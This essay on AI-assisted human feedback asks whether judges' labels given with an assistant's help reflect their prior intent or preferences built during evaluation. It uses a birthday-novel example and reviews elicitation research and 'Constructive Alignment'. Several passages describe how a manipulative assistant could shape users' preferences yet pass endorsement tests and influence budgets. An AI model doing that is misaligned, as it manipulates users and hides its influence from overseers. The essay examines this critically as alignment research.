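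The researchers tried to steer people toward one of two rules for comparing paths. One rule counts only the points earned on the path, and the other also counts the most the vehicle could still earn from where the path ends. The two rules can rank the same paths in opposite orders. Suppose a move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1, and the destination earns 50. A path of three moves that collects two coins but ends eight moves from the destination scores −1 and can finish with at most 41. A path of three moves that collects nothing but ends two moves away scores −3 and can finish with at most 45.

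The largest experiment had three groups of about 40 people. One group saw each path's score so far, another saw how many points the path lost compared with the best possible route, and a third saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but their choices moved toward whichever rule the numbers fit (p < 0.01). This is close to a test of two accurate assistants that stress different features.

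Smaller experiments tested whether training and question wording changed people's labels. Ten people in each training group learned one of the rules, practiced it with feedback, and then answered a question that told them to apply it. Their labels moved toward the rule. They also rated how often they agreed with it, where 7 meant always. The average was 4.2 for the rule favoring the path with the higher score so far, and 6.3 for the rule favoring the path with the best possible final score. Some people therefore applied a rule they only partly accepted, which is deference to instructions rather than a new preference.

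With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also made people's labels agree more with the score so far (p < 0.05). Asking about better decision-making had no detectable effect, perhaps because people's choices already fit that rule fairly well without prompting.

People may have learned the points better from the displays and training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can't rule this out, but they excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test. The exclusions were heavy in the smaller experiments, removing 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment. The researchers also argue that if people had just learned the points better, the same group's choices should have fit both rules best. Instead, each rule best fit the choices of the group steered toward it.

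This study gives good evidence that labels can change while the values that are supposed to determine them stay fixed, so a changed label doesn't prove that a preference changed. But the study didn't measure people's own values, so it can't show that the same methods would leave those values unchanged. Asking someone to focus on "immediate outcomes" when comparing two pieces of medical advice might well change what they care about.

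The study also shows that assigning values may not be enough to determine the right ranking. Every participant knew what a coin was worth, but the question "Which path do you prefer?" didn't specify whether to count what might happen after the path ended. Participants had to decide that themselves, so some may have constructed a ranking from values they fully understood. An experiment with a known right answer has to specify both the values and what to count when ranking.

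### A two-assistant experiment

One experiment could combine these designs. People would compare answers to practical questions, such as how to appeal a parking fine. In each pair, one answer would be more thorough and the other more readable, and judges in a trial run would have split about evenly between them. One answer in each pair, sometimes the thorough one and sometimes the readable one, would also contain a flaw that most readers miss. The researchers would randomly assign people to five groups:

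- no assistant
- a checked list of facts about both answers, including the flaw, in random order
- the same facts, with those about thoroughness first and a sentence on why thoroughness matters
- the same facts, with those about readability first and a sentence on why readability matters
- a recommendation chosen at random, with no facts or reasons

A week before the task, everyone would practice on a few hard comparisons, give a range of acceptable weights for the two qualities, and answer questions about their attitude to AI. On the day of the task, half of each group would record a verdict before seeing any help. After the final verdict, everyone would score both answers on each quality, so the researchers could check whether the groups believed the same things about the answers. A week later, all the groups would judge the same pairs again with the plain list of facts and no assistant.

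The main explanations predict different results:

| | If help corrects beliefs | If emphasis shifts weights | If judges defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alone, compared with no help | Verdicts move away from the flawed answer | Little change | Little change |
| Same facts, different emphasis | Both groups give similar verdicts | Each group leans toward the stressed quality | Similar verdicts, unless people take the emphasis as a recommendation |
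| Recommendation alone | Little change | Little change | Verdicts follow it |
| A week later, facts but no assistant | Groups that had the facts keep their verdicts | The gap between the emphasis groups lasts or fades | The recommendation's effect fades |

Several of these results could easily occur together. Measuring people's attitudes to AI would help separate deference from the other explanations, since skeptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer wrong suggestions. If deference explains the changes, skeptics should change their verdicts less than other people do, but a flaw they can see for themselves should persuade them about as often as it persuades anyone else.

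If the two emphasis groups differ, the ranges from the week before can help show whether the assistants replaced existing preferences or created new ones. The researchers would combine each person's range with the scores that person gave the two answers. Some people would have a settled ranking, meaning that the same answer wins at every weight in their range. If these people give the same verdicts under both assistants, and the gap comes from people whose winning answer changes within their range, then the assistants helped construct preferences that didn't exist before. If people with settled rankings also follow the emphasis, the assistants probably overrode existing preferences.

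A critique might also have reminded people of something they already cared about. To test this, the researchers could then show each emphasis group the critique it had missed and ask for another verdict. If the groups still disagree after reading the same two critiques, the order made a difference that reminders alone don't easily explain. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because people may have either recovered a held preference or constructed a new one from the same balanced set of reasons.

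The experiment would need many more people than most of the studies described here. If 55% of one emphasis group chose the thorough answer and 45% of the other did, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person judged one pair. Having each person judge several pairs would reduce that number.

Interpreting the results would still require assuming that the ranges people give beforehand reflect what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann say researchers can't avoid assumptions of this kind. Someone who thinks people construct those ranges when asked could accept every result and still deny that anyone in the experiment held a preference. The researchers could partly answer this objection by asking for the ranges twice, some weeks apart and in different words, and relying most on people whose answers agree.

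## Does a constructed judgment still measure user intent?

Suppose an experiment like this one showed that some people form a ranking only while they read a critique. Developers would then have to decide what to do with those people's verdicts. A skeptic would argue as follows:

1. A verdict measures a user's intent only if the intent existed before the evaluation and determined the verdict.
2. In some tasks, the assisted verdict depends on the assistant, and no earlier intent determined it.
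3. In those tasks, therefore, the verdict does not measure the user's intent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

### Does the intent have to come first?

Premise 1 is too strong because it requires the intent to determine the verdict. The reading on a bathroom scale depends partly on where a person stands, but the scale still measures weight as long as heavier people tend to get higher readings. A verdict can measure intent in the same way if users who want different things tend to choose differently.

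Suppose half of a group of users want a thorough answer and half want a readable one. An assistant always recommends the thorough answer. In both halves, 60% of users follow the recommendation and the rest choose what they wanted. Users who wanted thoroughness therefore always pick the thorough answer, and users who wanted readability pick it 60% of the time. If someone picks the thorough answer, the probability that they wanted it rises from 50% to only 62.5%, whereas someone who picks the readable answer certainly wanted it. A choice that goes against the assistant's advice is much better evidence of intent than one that agrees with it, but developers can't tell which is which if they record the choice without the advice.

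Whether the intent has to exist beforehand depends on what the developer wants to know. A user might read a draft and realize that she now wants a sequel. Her next verdict reflects a real intent, although she formed it during the session. It is good evidence of what she wants from now on, but not of whether the first draft met her original request.

A verdict can also be a decision rather than a report of an existing preference. If a tailor's customer has never thought about linings and picks a blue one, the tailor should use blue, because it is her coat. But he would be wrong to conclude that she wants blue linings in all her coats. Reward modeling depends on this kind of inference, because developers use verdicts on some outputs to predict how people would rate others.

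A weaker version of Premise 1 is more plausible: a verdict is evidence of a user's earlier intent only if a different intent would have made a different verdict more likely.

### Does the assistant ever settle the verdict?

Premise 2 makes two claims, and the first doesn't establish the second. When the programmer changed her verdict after learning about a crash, the change depended on the assistant but also on her wish for working code. For Premise 2 to hold, the assistant must settle something that the user's intent left open.

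The evidence that this happens is indirect. Biased writing assistants shifted the attitudes people reported afterward, but nobody in those experiments was choosing between AI outputs. Premise 2 is probably true of some choices between AI outputs, but nobody knows how many.

The skeptical argument's premise is about whole tasks, but most tasks include some comparisons that the user's intent settles and some that it doesn't. A user who asks for a gentle children's story will reject a gory draft whatever the assistant emphasizes, but her request may give her no reason to prefer one gentle draft to another. The skeptical argument is most convincing when it applies to single comparisons. If a user's intent gives her no more reason to choose one output than the other, her verdict is not evidence of that intent.

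### A clear intent without a preference

Suppose a woman asks an AI system to write a short fantasy novel for her nephew's tenth birthday. She wants it to be under 200 pages, exciting but not frightening, and hopeful at the end. The system writes two drafts that meet all these conditions. In one, the heroine returns to her village, and in the other she stays in the kingdom she has saved. The woman knows what she wants, but she has no preference between the drafts.

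This is different from liking the drafts equally. If she did, any small improvement to one would make it her favorite. Suppose the system fixes a slow chapter in the kingdom draft. She agrees that the draft has improved, but she still can't say whether it is better than the homecoming draft, because a faster chapter doesn't help her compare a homecoming with a new life.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this a preferential gap. Its example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper also mentions modeling intentions as partial plans, which suits the birthday novel because a plan can settle some things and leave others open.

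The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent a preferential gap. At best, it can give the two drafts equal scores. If the faster chapter then adds 0.5 to its draft's score, the formula predicts that the woman will choose the improved draft 62% of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as giving each option a range of values instead of a single score.

Now suppose an assistant summarizes both drafts and describes the homecoming as a satisfying return, and the woman picks that draft. Her label implies that a homecoming is better than a new life elsewhere, which was not part of her intent. If one draft had ended in despair, she would have rejected it with or without the assistant, and her label would have been evidence that she wanted the hopeful ending she asked for.

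Training can turn a small addition of this kind into a large change in what the system writes. Suppose the assistant leads 57% of users like her to choose the homecoming, which gives it a lead of about 0.3 in the reward model. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, training that works perfectly will multiply the odds of writing the homecoming instead of the other ending by

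e^(lead / β)

With β at 0.1, this is about 20. A model that used to write the two endings equally often would then write the homecoming 95% of the time, although none of these users had asked for one. Real training is less exact, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

### Unassisted judges also construct verdicts

The skeptical argument may seem to prove too much, because it would apparently rule out all human feedback. People who judge alone also construct some of their verdicts, so we could replace "the assistant" in premise 2 with "the wording of the question."

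The argument doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because in many comparisons what the user wants does favor one output. For the other comparisons, the skeptic can accept the result. If the woman had chosen between the two drafts without help, her verdict would not have been evidence of her intent either. This weakens the complaint that assistants replace preferences people would otherwise have reported, since she had no preference to replace.

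An assistant can still distort the results more than unassisted construction does, because it can push every judge in the same direction. If it raises the homecoming's share from 50% to 57%, adding more judges won't bring the share back down.

Unassisted judges can also share an influence. In the disease problem, everyone in a group read the same wording. Developers can often cancel such effects by varying the wording or the order of the answers. They could also vary the assistant, but they would need assistants that differ in what they emphasize.

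### Helping people form their values

Some of the researchers who found that people construct preferences concluded that whoever asks about them has to help, but worried about how much power this gives the elicitor, the person or procedure that draws out the values. In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein warn that when people don't know what they want, an elicitor can add random error by confusing them, add systematic error by hinting at the "correct" answer, or make their judgments too extreme by suggesting that their opinions are clearer than they are. In such cases, they write, "the method becomes the message". An assistant could distort judgments in the same ways with a confusing critique, a suggested verdict, or a tidy list of pros and cons.

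*Measuring Labile Values* recommends that people who elicit values acknowledge their role in creating them, work through the questions in a dialogue, and perhaps provide analytical tools. Even then, people's values may remain inconsistent, and we may sometimes have to admit that we don't know what we want and act accordingly. For a developer, this could mean offering judges a "no preference" button and excluding the pairs marked that way from training.

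Economists often ask people how much they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner lake, and in the United States the answers can help decide what a polluter owes. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) doubted that people have dollar values for such things. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, they proposed a detailed procedure for helping people form values.

In a 1979 study, people compared deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups put the causes in nearly the same order and gave them nearly the same multiples of the standard. On average, the first group rated a death caused by alcohol 0.91 times as serious as its standard and the second group 0.89 times, which implies losses of about $910,000 and $8,900. As with the wine prices, people seemed to know how the items ranked but not what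 dollar amounts to give them.

Gregory and colleagues therefore compare a good survey designer to an architect who builds a defensible value, and not to an archaeologist who uncovers one. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Experts supply the facts, and small groups of affected people say what matters to them. For pollution in Lake Michigan, this might include scenery, health, genetic diversity and jobs.
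2. The groups score the possible outcomes on each point from 0 to 100 and say how much each point counts. The analyst checks that the answers fit together. Someone who values one improvement twice as much as a second, and the second four times as much as a third, should value the first eight times as much as the third.
3. The analyst combines the scores into a total and converts it to dollars, using something with a known price, such as a ton of fish.
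4. The analyst changes the scores and weights to see which ones affect the total most, and can then ask the groups about those again.

This was a proposal, and they knew of nobody who had used the technique to price environmental resources. But an assistant could take the woman through similar steps. It could ask what she wants the book to do for her nephew, report facts about the drafts separately, and show her which draft wins under different weights. If small changes in the weights reversed the result, she would learn that she had no settled preference, which an ordinary comparison would not show.

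Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that every method of eliciting values affects those values, and that they can't know exactly how theirs would. Their safeguard is a written record that shows others what people took into account. They also object that in ordinary surveys the experts who write the questions decide which values count, so they ask affected people to supply the list. Their own analyst still has a lot of power, and may exclude a concern that the law treats as irrelevant, such as who caused the damage. If groups disagree, the analyst may also ask whether they would accept small changes that bring their totals closer together.

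A careful procedure can make a new preference more defensible, but it can't show that the preference existed beforehand. If the woman came to prefer the homecoming during the session, her verdict is a good reason to give her nephew that book, but it isn't evidence of what she meant when she asked for one. Gregory and colleagues judge environmental dollar values by the process that produced them, because they think there are no earlier values to compare them with.

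### Leaving the details to the system

The woman might reply that she deliberately let the system choose the ending. Leike and colleagues expect users to leave more and more details "to be filled in" as they come to trust automated systems. They compare recursive reward modeling to a company where managers evaluate only their direct reports and the user instructs the chief executive. A chief executive who orders a new office doesn't need an opinion about the door handles. Similarly, either ending could match what the woman intended.

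This is a good answer to the charge that the system disobeyed her, but it doesn't make her verdict a measurement of her intent. If she left the ending open, the label records how the assistant or the system filled it in. She also delegated the ending of only one book, but a reward model trained on her label may apply that choice to other people's books. The problem is worse with paid raters, because the users whose requests they judge may never have agreed to let them fill in anything.

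It can also be hard to tell whether a user has delegated a detail or overlooked it. Leike and colleagues warn that the evaluation has to cover every aspect of the outcome, because the new agent might push a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest that one agent could divide the evaluation into parts and another could point out what is missing. But if an agent tells the woman that she hasn't considered whether the ending is realistic, it may give her a concern she never had. Their other suggestion, to use feedback from later results in the real world, avoids this to some extent, because her nephew will either finish the book or give up on it whatever the assistant thinks of the ending.

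Users also need evidence before they trust a system with details. If they trust it because assisted verdicts have been favorable, and the verdicts were favorable because the assistant influenced them, the evidence is circular. A developer could avoid some of this circularity by asking users in advance which details they want to leave open.

### Learning values instead of preferences

*Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) takes Fischhoff's middle view that people construct specific preferences from more basic values. If this is right, developers might do better to learn those values.

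Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a preference, as RLHF uses the term, is a poor guide to what a person would endorse in a new situation, because it only ranks two options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. Values such as helpfulness or beauty are more informative, because calling something helpful or beautiful describes it as well as praising it.

They suggest modeling a decision in three stages. People first evaluate the options by each relevant value separately. They then try to weigh the values against each other, which may still leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide, even if their ranking is incomplete. The woman finds both drafts hopeful and exciting in the first stage, fails to rank them in the second, and picks one in the third because the task requires it. The label records only her final choice. If the developer also had the results of the first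 two stages, it would know that she wanted a hopeful story and had no settled view about where the heroine should live.

An assistant can influence all three stages. It can change what the woman counts as hopeful, how she weighs hope against excitement, or which draft she picks when she can't rank them. In the last case her values could stay the same, so a developer who learned her values would avoid the error in her label.

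But values may be no easier to measure than preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's decisions alone might not reveal enough about their values. They suggest using language models, which seem to learn from human text how people use words such as "helpful". The model's idea of a hopeful ending could then replace the woman's. *Deflecting the Value Compass* found that people's value priorities can shift when they interact with language models, so values aren't entirely fixed either. And even complete knowledge of her values might not be enough to rank the two drafts.

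Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward from preferences suits only narrow tasks and situations where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. For other systems, they want developers to aim for standards that fit the system's role, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake has agreed on. Judges could then answer a question like "Did the system do what the user asked?" without needing a preference about endings. They would still have to interpret the standards, and Buyl and colleagues found that principles of this kind leave judges a lot of discretion.

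### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people's preferences change at every level, from momentary wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values, so developers cannot treat them as a fixed target. People form preferences partly through interaction, including when someone asks about them. AI systems will therefore influence what people want, and Kanwal and Tran think alignment should include governing that influence.

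Their model describes each moment t with five quantities:

- xₜ is the state of the world, such as the two drafts.
- θₜ is what the person prefers, in all its layers.
- bₜ is what the person believes about the world.
- aₜ is what the AI does, such as writing a summary.
- mₜ is the design of the interaction, such as whether there is a "no preference" button.

The world, the preferences and the beliefs at the next moment depend on all five:

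(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Unlike Everitt and colleagues' model, this one allows an assistant to change what the judge prefers. It separates a corrected belief from a changed preference, although nobody can observe either directly. It also distinguishes the influence of the AI's learned behavior from the influence of the design, which people choose.

The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole interaction, which it can only estimate. Kanwal and Tran place five limits on how it may do so:

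- It must not cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
- The person must broadly endorse what happened when looking back from the end.
- Its influence on preferences must stay within a budget.
- It must not, on average, increase errors in the factual beliefs that shape preferences.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

To measure influence, they compare the system with a baseline, which is some other way the interaction could have gone:

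Δ(t) = distance between the average θₜ with the system and the average θₜ with the baseline

The system may not exceed a maximum Δ at any moment or a maximum total Δ over time. But Δ compares average preferences, so it can miss some influence. Suppose an assistant stresses either thoroughness or readability at random, moving a judge's weight on thoroughness from 0.5 to either 0.65 or 0.35. The average is still 0.5, so Δ is zero if the weight would have stayed at 0.5 without the assistant. Yet the assistant may have decided every close verdict. Comparing the whole spread of possible preferences would reveal this influence.

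A broader worry is that the theory permits developers to steer people. Kanwal and Tran call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable", and they want systems that can predict how their actions will change what people want. The limits are supposed to prevent manipulation, but a manipulative assistant could easily satisfy two of them. The endorsement test uses the preferences a person has at the end, which the system helped to form. An assistant that had taught the woman to love homecomings would pass it, and would pass more easily the better it had taught her. The influence budget depends on the baseline, for which Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. A developer who chose a baseline that was as persuasive as its own assistant, and in the same direction, could report no influence.

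They also accept that a system may need to intervene when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Few people would object to helping someone overcome an addiction, but somebody has to decide which other preferences need correcting.

Kanwal and Tran openly leave the baseline and the limits unspecified. They describe both as partly moral choices and argue that other approaches make such choices without stating them. A developer who judges a system only by whether people are satisfied can't tell whether the system served them or changed what they wanted.

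Forbidding all influence is also impractical. Kanwal and Tran discuss a proposal by Micah Carroll and colleagues to allow a way of acting only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every version of the person's preferences. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in practice it might often be the only option that does.

A developer could make the endorsement test stricter by also checking for conflicts with the preferences people had before the session. The woman's choice of the homecoming draft would pass because it didn't conflict with anything she wanted beforehand, but a general rule that her stories should end with a homecoming might fail.

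### What a developer can claim about the label

The label on the birthday novel could support several claims, and each requires different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| With this assistant's help, the user chose the homecoming draft. | A record of the choice and of what the assistant showed her |
| The draft does what she asked. | A check against the conditions she set beforehand |
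| She accepts this draft for her nephew. | Her decision, made with accurate information |
| She wanted a homecoming. | Signs of that wish before the session, or the same choice after help with a different emphasis |

The developer could truthfully make the first three claims in this case, but not the last. A statement such as "users prefer our new model's stories" is misleading if the developer has evidence only for the first claim and readers take it to mean the last.

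The developer has to be even more careful if it also built the assistant. Leike and colleagues say that the agents in their scheme could share parameters or even be copies of the same agent. An assistant that is a copy of the novelist may praise homecomings for the same reason that the novelist writes them. The users' approval would then partly measure how consistent the model's judgments are with its own writing. Models also score much higher against labels from people who saw the models' suggestions.

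A developer may also benefit from certain verdicts. If short answers cost less to produce, an assistant that stresses brevity could lead users to approve of them. The developer might not intend this, but it could cite the approval as proof that it gave users what they wanted. Similarly, few people would let a company that had polluted a lake write the survey used to price the damage, even if every statement in it were true.

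Following Gregory and colleagues, the developer could publish the judges' labels with a record of what the assistant showed them. It could also give some judges an assistant from another company, although models trained on similar text may share preferences. It could tell users what the reward model has inferred about them and let them correct it. If it told the woman that she seems to like stories that end with a homecoming, she could answer that she doesn't mind either way.
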